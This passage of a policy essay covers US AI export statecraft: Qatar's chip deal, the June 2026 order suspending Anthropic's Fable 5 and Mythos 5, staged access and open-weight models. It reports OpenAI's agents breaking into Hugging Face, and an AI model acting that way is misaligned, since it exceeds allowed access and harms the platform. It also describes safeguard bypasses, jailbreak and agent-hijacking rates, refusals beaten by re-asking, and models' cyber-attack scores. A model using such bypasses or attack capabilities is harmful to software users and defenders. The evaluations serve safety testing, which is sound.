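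The programme may also cover only a small part of American AI exports. Leicht expects cloud companies to build most of the computing capacity abroad without government-led deals, wherever they see a business case. Those data centres would create dependence too, but Washington would have less say over which countries became dependent.

### Qatar's 300,000 chips

The Gulf states want to own AI infrastructure and can afford it. Axios' *AI+ Government* describes Qatar's aim as benefiting from the AI boom without giving up control. On 23 November 2026 the Commerce Department (2026) announced an agreement that gives Qatar part of what it wants. Commerce will authorise exports of up to 300,000 advanced chips through 2028, with up to 100,000 for QAI, the national AI company, and up to 200,000 for American-operated data centres in Qatar.

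These figures are ceilings, so Qatar may buy fewer. Deliveries at the limit would average a little under 150,000 chips a year, compared with the 500,000 a year that the United Arab Emirates would reportedly import under its 2025 partnership. However, Qatar's national company gets a one-third share, which is larger than the 20 per cent reported for G42 in the Emirates.

The agreement sets requirements for physical access, remote access and "know your customer" checks, in which an operator verifies who is using its computers. BIS will monitor compliance. The checks allow limited surveillance because they create records of who uses the chips. Commerce's announcement does not specify penalties, who will own the American-run data centres, or how much of their capacity Qatari customers will get. American operators might therefore use many of the 200,000 chips to serve customers elsewhere.

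Washington has different powers over the two groups of chips:

| | Up to 100,000 chips for QAI | Up to 200,000 chips for American-run data centres |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the total | One third | Two thirds |
| Who runs them | QAI, or a company it hires | American companies |
| What Washington could do within days | Little, unless an American company runs them | Order the operators to suspend customers |
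| What Washington could do over years | Refuse new chips and support | Refuse new chips and support |
| What Washington could learn | What monitoring and customer checks reveal | The same, plus what it can lawfully obtain from the operators |

The split gives Qatar real ownership while American companies operate most of the hardware. It works best for Washington if QAI's customers also depend on services from the American-run sites. If QAI can run everything important on its own third, a threat to close the other two thirds would mainly hurt the American companies and their foreign customers.

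Qatar has leverage too. The data centres would stand on its territory and use its electricity, and it hosts Al Udeid, the largest American military base in the Middle East. The Commerce Department also linked the deal to a May 2025 economic partnership with Qatar worth at least $1.2 trillion, which includes investment in the United States. A president who wanted to cut Qatar off would have to consider all of this first.

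### "They build it; it's yours"

In New Delhi, Kratsios promised foreign governments that American companies could build them large, independent AI infrastructure. "They build it; it's yours," he said. He defined sovereignty as owning and using the best technology, with infrastructure, data and models under the country's own control. He denied that Washington wanted to lock customers in to one supplier. GovAI's proposal to encourage reliance on American providers conflicts with that position.

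The promise and the policy are compatible up to a point. A country might own the building, the chips and the data, and still need America for the next generation of chips and the best closed models. Washington would then have only slow forms of leverage. If the country also ran an open-weight model with its own engineers, a cut-off would do little immediate harm. The pressure might take years to build, which would make it of little use to Washington in a takeoff lasting months.

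Chavez (2026), in *The Sovereignty Gap in U.S. AI Statecraft*, argues that Washington is offering sovereignty on its own terms while many countries are trying to depend less on the United States. Withholding the best models makes that offer less credible. Brookings' *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models scorches its hopes* argues that the United States can hardly export the full set of American AI technology while refusing its most advanced models to all foreign nationals.

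People who favour adoption first reasonably reply that the United States gains more from selling its technology than from being able to cut customers off. Sales pay for research and factories, engineers who learn on American systems go on using them, and other companies design products to work with those systems. The America First Policy Institute's *Exporting American AI to Create Jobs, Grow Our Economy, and Beat China* adds that American standards for developing and using AI will spread along with the technology. On this view, "it's yours" is simply a good sales pitch, because a supplier that never threatens its customers gives them less reason to leave. CNAS (2026) warns that sellers of closed models already risk losing customers to cheaper and more flexible Chinese models.

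The argument about revenue is the strongest part of this reply. The Commerce Department values the Qatar exports at tens of billions of dollars, and American companies would earn that money whether or not Washington used its leverage. The argument about habit is also plausible, although habit should hold better for clouds and chips than for models, which are easier to swap. The claim about standards is weaker. The European Union relies heavily on American technology companies and still writes its own privacy and AI rules, which those companies must follow there.

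The strength of this reply depends on how fast takeoff is. If AI improves gradually, sales would have decades to build revenue and habit, and Washington could let partners own nearly everything they buy. In a fast takeoff, the ability to redirect or shut down a large cluster within days would be urgent, and years of friendly sales would not give Washington that power over chips a partner owned and ran itself. Officials who take both possibilities seriously would let buyers own smaller clusters for sensitive public services and keep the largest sites under American operators.

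## Keeping the option to withhold frontier models

The third hedge postpones the hardest decision, whether to withhold frontier models. Under it, American companies sell access to their models abroad, and the US government intervenes only if a model proves too dangerous to share, or so powerful that sharing it would give away a decisive advantage. Economists call such a choice a real option. Keeping it open means giving something up, but it is valuable because its holder can decide after learning more.

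A permanent ban on foreign access would lose revenue in every scenario where AI turns out to be an ordinary technology, while an unconditional promise of access could be disastrous in a fast takeoff. If Washington keeps the option to withhold models, it loses sales only of the models it withholds, and only while it withholds them. But foreign customers, knowing it can do this, may rely on American models less.

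The option is usable only if five conditions hold:

- The weights stay with the developer, or with companies that will obey an order to stop serving the model.
- The government has legal authority to give that order, and a court would uphold it.
- The developer can tell users apart, so that it can cut off some and keep serving the rest.
- Officials learn of the danger in time, preferably before release, because nobody can take back the answers a model has already given.
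- There is a partial setting between on and off, such as access for vetted hospitals and allied security agencies.

In June 2026 the US government used the option for the first time, and the episode tested all five.

### The June 2026 directive

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the general public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of organisations in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's defensive cybersecurity programme. Anthropic claims in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts.

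At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. He wrote that the company needed a licence before providing either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", and threatened criminal and civil penalties if it did not comply. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) quotes this wording from a copy seen by Bloomberg. Anthropic had less than ninety minutes to comply, according to Gizmodo's *Feds' Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic's Most Powerful Models*. In export law, a foreign person is anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, or any organisation incorporated outside the United States. The order therefore applied to a bank in London, an engineer in California on a work visa, and some of Anthropic's own researchers.

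Lutnick had not told Anthropic to cut off Americans, but the company could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce Department officials on 15 June, and the two sides then spoke daily. On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Under its terms, Anthropic no longer needed a licence to give Mythos 5 to organisations named in an annex, to their foreign employees, or to its own foreign employees. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time". Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that more than 100 American institutions were approved, including large companies and government agencies.

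Fable 5 stayed off, although it had stronger safeguards. The version with fewer safeguards was easier to restore because it had few users, and they were known by name.

Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide the next day, 19 days after the shutdown. 9to5Mac reports that in exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks in the models, work with the government on protocols for future releases, and report malicious activity. Mythos 5 was available again to the approved American organisations, but Anthropic was still negotiating access for its other Glasswing partners in the US and abroad.

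### Disputed reasons for the order

Both sides agree that a tester found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, but they disagree about how serious the finding was and how Anthropic responded. Anthropic says the tester was Amazon, which invests in the company and supplies it with computing power.

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) relays the government's account from David Sacks, the former White House AI czar. Sacks said that the bypass could help someone operate a cyber weapon, and that Anthropic refused the administration's request to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Lutnick formally cited a different reason, the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models, according to a Reuters report in the Miami Herald, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. Semafor reported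 another worry, that Anthropic had given Mythos to a partner with close links to China, reportedly a South Korean telecoms company.

All three concerns could be real, but they call for different remedies. Better safeguards would deal with a bypass, and stricter vetting would deal with an unsuitable partner. Neither obviously requires banning all foreign users.

On the evening of the order, Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter contained no specific details of the danger, and that the technique amounted to asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. Anthropic later tested other models on the same task, and several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every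 model Anthropic tested could do the same, even its small Haiku 4.5. Anthropic then trained a new filter, which it says blocks the technique more than 99 per cent of the time but also refuses harmless coding requests more often.

Anthropic's tests are specific enough that someone with the Amazon report could repeat them. But the company chose them itself, and it had filed for a stock market listing weeks earlier. The government has published no evaluation to compare with them. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told a House committee in July that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks (S&P Global, 2026). Asked who did the analysis, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.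 If so, it is hard to see why the old safeguards justified a worldwide ban.

The company and the administration were also in conflict. Earlier in the year the government had tried to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk", and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the export order. This doesn't prove that the order was retaliation, but it left foreign customers unable to tell whether Washington had acted on a security finding or a grudge.

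### Is a model's reply an export?

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, in which BIS privately tells one company that a particular export now needs a licence. The requirement takes effect at once, without public comment. BIS had previously used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation on goods and technology that might reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. The firm says that using these grounds to require a licence for every foreign person, whatever the country or purpose, is unprecedented.

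Both grounds require an export, and it is unclear whether there was one. When someone in Toronto sends Fable 5 a question, the model runs on Anthropic's servers and only text comes back. Rozenshtein separates the things a control might cover, and the legal case differs for each.

| What the control covers | Whom it would affect | How well it fits existing export law |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | Anyone abroad who received a copy, and foreign employees who handle them | Well, because the weights are the technology itself |
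| Particular answers, such as code for a cyberattack | Foreign users who obtain those answers | Arguably, if an answer is information needed to develop or use a controlled item |
| Any use of the model | Every foreign user | Poorly, because BIS has not treated remote use of software as an export |

Lutnick's letter covered all use, including remote use. But in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS had told companies that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Those opinions were still on its website when the letter went out. The House's January vote to extend export law to remote access also suggests that many legislators thought existing law did not cover it.

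To withhold a model from foreigners inside the United States, the government has to rely on the "deemed export" rule, which treats releasing controlled technology to a foreign person on American soil as exporting it to that person's home country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that showing a user only the model's answers is not such a release, because the weights, architecture and source code stay hidden.

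The government's best reply is that access gives away some of the technology, because rivals can distil a model from its answers. In response, the essay compares those answers to object code, the machine-readable form of a program. A skilled engineer can work backwards from object code to something like the source code, yet the deemed-export rule expressly excludes object code. If slow reconstruction doesn't count as a release there, it is hard to see why distillation should. The comparison is persuasive as a reading of the current rule, but it helps only foreigners inside the United States and doesn't address whether Congress should change the law.

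No court has settled the question. Legion, an American legal software company that employs Canadian developers in Canada, sued on 23 June to overturn the order. Sawicki (2026) reported on 7 July, in *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*, that Legion had dropped the case after the government withdrew the restriction.

The next company to receive such a letter will therefore have to choose, as Anthropic did, between obeying at once and risking criminal penalties to test an uncertain legal theory. Most would obey. Weak authority may be enough for an emergency lasting weeks, because the order achieves its purpose before a judge rules on it, but it is a poor basis for withholding a model for a year.

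### Rules and practice since June

On 2 June, ten days before the directive, President Trump signed an executive order setting up a voluntary process through which developers could show the government a new model up to 30 days before release and agree with officials on "trusted partners" for early access. At the July hearing, Representative Ami Bera questioned whether the government could make the next developer come forward. Kessler answered that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread. The process remains voluntary, but the June directive showed developers that the government might use those tools if they ignored it.

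On 26 June, the day of Lutnick's second letter, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners whose names it had given the government. It did this at the government's request and called it a short-term step. Axios reports that the company considered the government's reviews unsustainable.

In November BIS published a rule on remote access to chips rather than models. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that exporters now need a licence if they know advanced chips are going to a data centre that gives Chinese-headquartered companies more than a set amount of computing power. The rule took effect on 19 November and formally rescinded the Framework for AI Diffusion.

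The rule applies to computing power and sets no test for withholding a particular model. It still matters for the legal argument because BIS again claimed power over a service it had previously said was outside its rules. WilmerHale points out that the House bill on remote access has not become law, which leaves BIS's authority for parts of the new rule unclear.

Washington can act very differently when it writes a general rule. The November rule has a numerical threshold, an exception for systems that only recommend products or content, 90 days for existing data centres to apply for licences, and a 60-day comment period. The June letter had nothing comparable, though dangerous capability is much harder to measure than computing power.

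The rescinded Framework was at least an attempt to set a standard for models. According to Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI*, it exempted any closed model less powerful than the best open-weight one, as measured by the computing operations used in training. The exemption is sound in principle because withholding a model achieves little if foreigners can download a better one, though training compute is a crude measure of danger.

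### Staged access by developers

Companies also withhold models on their own initiative, usually before release. Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model, to a few trusted organisations. On 30 September Google similarly restricted Gemini 4 Argon, its most powerful model. *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns*, an AFP report in Arab News, says that only vetted cybersecurity experts could use it at first, and that Google voluntarily gave the US government early access.

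Google provides Gemini 4 Argon through its Fairwind Program, which gives priority to defenders such as governments, healthcare providers and telecoms companies. Google vets each organisation, limits access to approved teams and forbids partners to resell or share the model, according to Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks*. Google plans to extend Argon to paying customers later but gave no date for a public release.

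Foreign organisations do get into these programmes, though it is hard to tell how many or on what terms. Anthropic refers to international partners in Project Glasswing, and the South Korean company in Semafor's report was apparently one of them. In *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises*, Google reports more than 650 Fairwind partners globally. That figure covers the whole programme, which also offers a smaller cybersecurity model, so it does not show how many foreign partners have used Argon.

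Staged access solves the problem that caused the worldwide shutdown in June, because the developer knows every customer and can remove one without affecting the rest. It also disappoints fewer people, since customers who have never had a model cannot have built anything on it. Legion had used Fable 5 for at most three days, but it told the court that losing the model did it "immediate, irreparable and existential" harm, according to Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models*. Litigants have a strong incentive to exaggerate, but a company that had relied on a model for a year would have a much stronger complaint.

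The method has limits as a national policy. Vetting works for hundreds of organisations but not for the hundreds of millions of people Anthropic says could use Fable 5. A developer also earns nothing from a model it holds back, and it cannot stop a competitor from releasing an equally capable one. The state therefore needs some power over a company that refuses to wait.

### Speed against published standards

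The most common criticism of the June order is that nobody outside the government knew what standard Anthropic had failed. On 18 June four members of the House wrote to Lutnick to ask what would persuade him to restore access, who would decide, and whether he had judged other models by the same standard (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). They also asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public-notice process that they said the law requires. Kessler later said that the order had not gone through interagency review and did not need to.

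Security professionals objected because finding software flaws to repair them takes the same skills as finding flaws to exploit. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking Lutnick to lift the restrictions, according to HealSecurity's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*. The size of the harm is uncertain. If weaker models could do the work in the Amazon report, as Anthropic maintains, defenders could use those models instead. The loss of Mythos 5 was more serious, because by Anthropic's account no other model could replace it.

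Critics also fear that withholding American models helps competitors, and evidence from July gives some idea of how much. Woodward and Rogoyski report that British and American government institutes tested Kimi K3, a newer model whose weights the Chinese company Moonshot AI was about to publish. On 41 tasks involving flaws in V8, the engine that runs code in Google's Chrome browser, Kimi K3 never became able to run code of its choice, while the most capable closed models did so on an average of 20 tasks. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, and the strongest closed models completed it in six or seven.

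The testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards, so the results are more relevant to Mythos 5 than to Fable 5. They suggest that withholding Mythos 5 denied foreigners something they could not get elsewhere, at least for the time being. Withholding Fable 5 denied them much less, if its safeguards worked as well as Anthropic says.

In the government's defence, officials had to act quickly, because ordinary rule-making takes months and an attacker with a powerful new tool may need only days. The Commerce Department's spokesman also pointed out that the department had resolved its concerns within two weeks. These are good arguments for an emergency power, and Anthropic accepts that the government should have one. Days before the letter arrived, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for a power to block models that pose unacceptable risks, with third-party assessment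 and protection against political favouritism.

Officials can publish a standard in advance and still enforce it within hours, which weakens the case for acting without criteria. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could describe the capabilities that worry it and list them in an existing temporary category of export controls. Anthropic is drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others that would rate a bypass on four points: how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easily others could discover it. Companies should not alone decide how dangerous their products are, but if the government had used a similar scale in June, the two sides could at least have argued about the same facts.

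No list will anticipate every danger, so Washington would still need a way to respond to unforeseen ones. An emergency order that expired after a few weeks unless officials published their reasons would let the government act quickly and give customers some idea of how long an interruption might last.

### What worked and what was missing

The shutdown took only hours because companies that obeyed the order held the weights, and no foreign government could keep the service running. This was a fairly easy case, because Anthropic complied at once and the order covered only one developer. The result might be different if a copy of the weights were running in a Gulf data centre whose host wanted to keep it. The government's legal authority was strong enough to make Anthropic obey, but nobody knows whether a court would uphold it.

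The US government and Britain's AI Security Institute helped test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before launch, but the finding that alarmed officials came from Amazon and led to action only after the public release. The 30-day preview might catch such problems earlier, if developers use it.

Separating foreign users from domestic ones also failed, so a restriction on foreigners became a worldwide shutdown. Stricter identity checks for the most capable models would help, although a determined foreign agency could still work through an American front company. Officials did allow partial access to Mythos 5 by approving organisations one at a time. This took them two weeks, and the approved institutions were American, so allies were still waiting when the controls ended.

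If AI advances slowly, Washington has years to correct these faults. In a takeoff lasting months, two weeks without access could leave an allied hospital or power grid exposed while attackers gain much better tools. The easiest way to prepare is to keep a list of vetted allied institutions and agree in advance that they will keep access when others lose it.

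## Promoting American open-weight models

When foreign customers lost access to Fable 5 in June 2026, they learned how quickly Washington could switch off an American model. The fourth hedge is to promote American open-weight models, which anyone can download and nobody can switch off. American developers publish the weights of some of their systems and keep the most capable ones closed. The government can encourage publication by providing money and computing power, or by not restricting developers who publish.

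### Customers who refuse an off switch

Chinese developers took advantage of the June order at once. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) reports that Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the next day under a permissive licence and advertised it as available across borders. A day later, Rio de Janeiro's city government published a model built on Alibaba's Qwen. Such models take more than a day or two to build, so only their marketing can have been a response to the order, though the paper describes both releases that way. Its other examples are better evidence of lasting demand for Chinese models. Singapore's national model and the United Arab Emirates' K2-Think also build on Qwen, and both countries are close partners of the United States.

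James Lewis, writing for CEPA, a transatlantic policy think tank, says that open models attract buyers partly because no country can suddenly ban their use. If that is what these buyers want, better terms for a closed American model will not persuade them, and Washington can only try to get them to build on an American open model rather than a Chinese one.

An American open model could also avoid some drawbacks of the Chinese ones. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* cites 2025 tests by CAISI. When testers used common jailbreaks, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests, against 8 per cent for American reference models. Attackers could also hijack agents built on DeepSeek about 12 times as often as those built on the American models. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss resisted hijacking at least as well as any DeepSeek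 model, so openness itself was not the cause. The tests are more than a year old, and Chinese models have changed a lot since. The institute adds that there is no public evidence of a Chinese state backdoor, although buyers cannot reliably check for one.

American companies want such models too. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the main platform for sharing open models. When Hugging Face's staff asked closed frontier models to help analyse the attack, their safeguards blocked the requests. The staff completed the analysis with GLM-5.2, running on their own servers.

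### What publishers keep and what they lose

Microsoft's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) is the industry's fullest case for open weights. More than 270 companies and organisations had signed it by 3 August. The signatories argue that open weights let start-ups, universities and public bodies build on advanced models without training their own or paying frontier prices for routine work.

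A country that publishes popular models keeps several advantages after others download them. Engineers learn to use the models and build tools for them, which can turn one developer's design choices into common standards. The models also reflect some of their makers' views. According to the Manhattan Institute, CAISI found that DeepSeek's models, even when users ran them on their own machines, repeated misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives four times as often as American models did.

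Hardware makers benefit most obviously. The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang's return to Nvidia brings open-weight AI debate to forefront* explains that open models spread demand for Nvidia's chips beyond a handful of leading laboratories. The developer earns much less because any cloud company can host the model, and competition among hosts pushes the price towards the cost of computing. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reports that Google and OpenAI signed the letter although they sell mostly closed models, and that Anthropic did not sign it.

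The influence a country gains from open models may not last long. Meta's Llama was the leading American family of open models, but *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) found that its share of new "derivatives", models made by adapting an existing one, fell from 44 per cent in August 2024 to 11 per cent by February 2026. On OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many different models, Meta's share of open-model use fell from 37.4 per cent to zero in a year. Because users can easily switch to another open model, a country has to keep publishing good ones to keep its influence.

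A developer that publishes a model's weights permanently loses the ability to recall the model or monitor how people use it. The UK's AI Security Institute explains in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that the developer of a closed model can detect misuse, ban users, improve safeguards and withdraw the model. None of these measures works on other people's copies of a model whose weights are public. Developers can train a model to refuse harmful requests, but people who have the weights can often undo that training easily. In the institute's tests, DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a hacking task, and the testers got past the refusals by asking again.

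The letter's signatories concede that developers lose control of weights once they release them and that modified versions are hard to trace. A licence can forbid harmful uses, but it restrains only people who choose to comply. The US government had a similar problem with encryption software in the 1990s.

### Chinese and American open models in 2026

The leading Chinese open-weight model families are Alibaba's Qwen, DeepSeek, Z.ai's GLM and Moonshot AI's Kimi. American developers have published fewer strong open-weight models. OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super was in wide use by the spring of 2026, and Google released Gemma 4 in April. That spring, Meta offered Muse Spark only through its own service, but it returned to open weights in August with Muse Glimmer.

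Lambert and Brand track about 1,500 language models on Hugging Face. By March 2026, Chinese models had 1.15 billion downloads, about 56 per cent of the total, and American models had 723 million, about 35 per cent. China had taken the lead only in the summer of 2025. A wider count by Hugging Face (2026), which includes other kinds of model, gave China 41 per cent of the past year's downloads.

Download counts are a poor measure of use. Automated software tests fetch the same small model repeatedly, while a bank may download a large one once and run it for years. Small models, those with fewer than 10 billion parameters, make up about three quarters of the downloads Lambert and Brand count, and small Qwen models account for much of China's lead.

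OpenRouter measures use more directly, but its customers are developers who like to switch models, so they may not represent hospitals or ministries. In January 2026, Chinese models had 72.7 per cent of the traffic to its ten most-used open models. By April, Chinese models had more than 45 per cent of weekly traffic across open and closed models, according to the Manhattan Institute.

Some American open-weight models are popular. Lambert and Brand compare each model's downloads with a target for its size. gpt-oss-120b and Nemotron 3 Super reached roughly 17 to 20 times their targets, while DeepSeek V3.2 fell well short. American developers therefore seem to be losing more because they don't release models regularly than because users aren't interested. Licences matter as well. Among releases with more than 20 billion parameters, 81 per cent of Chinese models carry one of two very permissive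 licences, compared with 29 per cent of American ones.

### Federal policy

The Trump administration supports open weights mainly by declining to regulate them. On 4 August 2026 it showed AI companies its plan for testing new models before release. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported that the plan would exempt open models. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), which summarises American press reports, says the voluntary tests cover only closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking ability. Open models might face review later if their abilities improve sharply.

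This exemption is backwards for a government worried about irreversible harm, because officials test models that developers can withdraw but not open-weight models, whose release is permanent. The exemption is reasonable while American open models are far behind the frontier, but reviewing a dangerous model after publication is too late to keep it out of circulation.

Other support has been modest. The White House's August list of 15 critical technologies leaves out open-weight AI (Stan, 2026, *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI*). In November the Republican chairs of two House committees asked the administration to give American publishers more access to computing power and to bar federal agencies and contractors from using Chinese open models. The administration was separately considering a rule that would make American companies disclose their use of Chinese models.

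Disclosure rules and bans would create demand for American open models at home, but they might reduce it abroad by reminding buyers that governments can interfere even with open models. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend open models to smaller countries as insurance, and say this insurance is both more capable and more politically exposed than people commonly assume.

### How far open models trail

The most widely used estimate comes from Epoch AI, a research institute whose Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Since January 2026, the best open models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of eight points, or about four months. Kimi K2.6, an open model released in April 2026, scored 151.6. Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 in November 2025, so Kimi K2.6 was at least five months behind it. The scores have wide margins of error, so any lag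 in months is approximate.

The lag also depends on the task. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* collects several of Epoch's estimates of the lag, and Britain's AI Security Institute has measured hacking ability separately.

| Published | Source | What it measured | How far open models trailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | General capability | About 3 months |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | General capability | About 4 months |
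| July 2026 | UK AISI | Hacking tasks and simulated attacks | 4 to 7 months |
| September 2026 | Epoch AI | Furniture assembly, from photographs | About 7 months |
| October 2026 | Epoch AI | Hacking ability | 6 to 7 months |

The British institute had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months for open models released from January to September 2025, so the lag in hacking had narrowed by mid-2026. Epoch's later figure doesn't show that the lag widened again, because the two groups use different tests. In ordinary office work, the lag may already matter little. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judge in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do much of the coding and agent work that customers pay Anthropic for.

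### The Kimi K3 assessment

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) is the most detailed public test of an open model close to the frontier. The two institutes published it on 23 July, days before Moonshot was due to release the model's weights. They tested Kimi K3 on flaws in the Chrome browser and on a simulated company network, and the strongest closed models did far better on both.

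The Chrome test, ExploitBench, measures whether a model can carry out increasingly serious attacks, from crashing the browser's engine to running code of the model's choice. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious level, but it scored 32 per cent overall, ahead of GLM-5.2 at 24 per cent.

The simulated network has about 20 machines, and an attack on it takes 32 steps. The institutes estimate that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete the attack. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the strongest American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting the attack.

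Kimi K3's one complete attack in ten attempts is more worrying than it sounds if an attacker can try again cheaply. If each attempt succeeds one time in ten, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in 22 attempts is

1 − 0.9²² ≈ 0.90

The British institute estimates that a similar run with GLM-5.2 costs about $46, so 22 attempts would cost about $1,000. Real attackers would find it harder, because the simulated network had no defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms, and a deliberately built route through it, and the testers gave the model its first foothold. One success in ten attempts is also a very rough estimate of the true success rate.

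The comparison with the American models, which ran without their safeguards, is also weak because the way Moonshot hosted Kimi K3 let the institutes run only a few tests on it. Its overall hacking score is based on ExploitBench alone. TechInformed confirms that Moonshot later released the weights, so anyone with enough hardware can now run the model.

By October an open model had worried security researchers more by turning published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the updates. Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Starting from the fixes is easier than finding the flaws, but criminals can use an open model even if it is less capable than frontier models.

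### Publishing under slow and fast takeoff

The harm a release adds depends on what people could already download. In World Seven, where AI is bounded and easy to copy, releasing an American model no better than Kimi K3 or GLM-5.3 gives an attacker almost nothing new. The developer loses some sales but can still sell its newer closed models. Publishing is good policy in this world, and refusing to publish mostly leads users to choose Qwen instead.

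Publishing helps rivals more in World Five, where progress is bounded but catching up is hard, because they could not soon have built the model themselves. But Chinese open models would also be further behind in that world, so an American developer could publish a year-old model and still offer the best free product.

A fast takeoff weakens this reasoning. The AI Futures group's estimate, that the length of task AI can complete doubles about every four months, gives a rough idea of what different delays achieve:

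- A model 4 months behind the frontier handles tasks about half as long as the best model can.
- A model 12 months behind handles tasks about an eighth as long.
- If takeoff shortened the doubling time to one month, a model 4 months behind would handle tasks about a sixteenth as long.

Even as an older model falls further behind the frontier, it may be far more dangerous than anything available a year earlier. Its safety depends on what it can do, which its distance from the frontier indicates only roughly. In April 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute saw some of its largest jumps in hacking ability, with Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. At the institute's estimated lag of four to seven months, open models would have matched them between August and November, though the institute warned that its estimate could not predict whether they would.

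In World One, where superintelligence is close and hard to copy, published weights could also help a rival automate its own AI research. The rival would still need chips to run many copies, so keeping compute at home limits the damage. Keeping compute at home does less to stop a small group that needs only one copy, so publication can be a mistake even if states can easily copy superintelligence. China might reproduce the model within months, but publication would also give it to a criminal gang that could not reproduce it.

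### Releasing only older models

The obvious compromise is to publish models well behind the frontier. OpenAI did something like this in August 2025, when it released gpt-oss-120b two days before GPT-5. On Epoch's index, gpt-oss-120b scored 140.8 and GPT-5 scored 150. The open model also scored slightly below Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was more than five months old, and below a Qwen model released 11 days before it, which scored 145.8. gpt-oss-120b still found many users, so a model can be somewhat behind and remain attractive, at least if it runs well on common hardware.

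A safe delay before the open release of models with hacking ability has to be long enough for defenders to use the closed frontier models first. If defenders need two months to find and fix the flaws a new model exposes, and hospitals and utilities need eight more to install the fixes, the safe delay is ten months. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* quotes a critic of open release who says a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. But Chinese open models trail the frontier by four to seven months in hacking, so hospitals would be exposed for three to six months whatever American publishers did. An American release in the tenth month would add little danger, but by then the American model would be competing with better Chinese ones.

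For some dangers, no delay before releasing a model's weights is long enough. Anthropic's Dario Amodei argues that a sufficiently capable model could help people use public information to spread infectious disease. Human bodies can't be patched like software, and new vaccines can take years. A model with that ability should stay closed however old it is, because even a small chance of catastrophe can outweigh ordinary gains when the release can't be reversed.

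Testing each model is therefore better than requiring a fixed delay before publication. Independent testers would try to remove the model's safeguards and retrain it for harmful work, as an attacker would. They would approve publication if the result was no more dangerous than existing open models. This limit has to be strict because if American and Chinese developers each released models slightly more dangerous than the last, the small increases would soon make open models much more dangerous.

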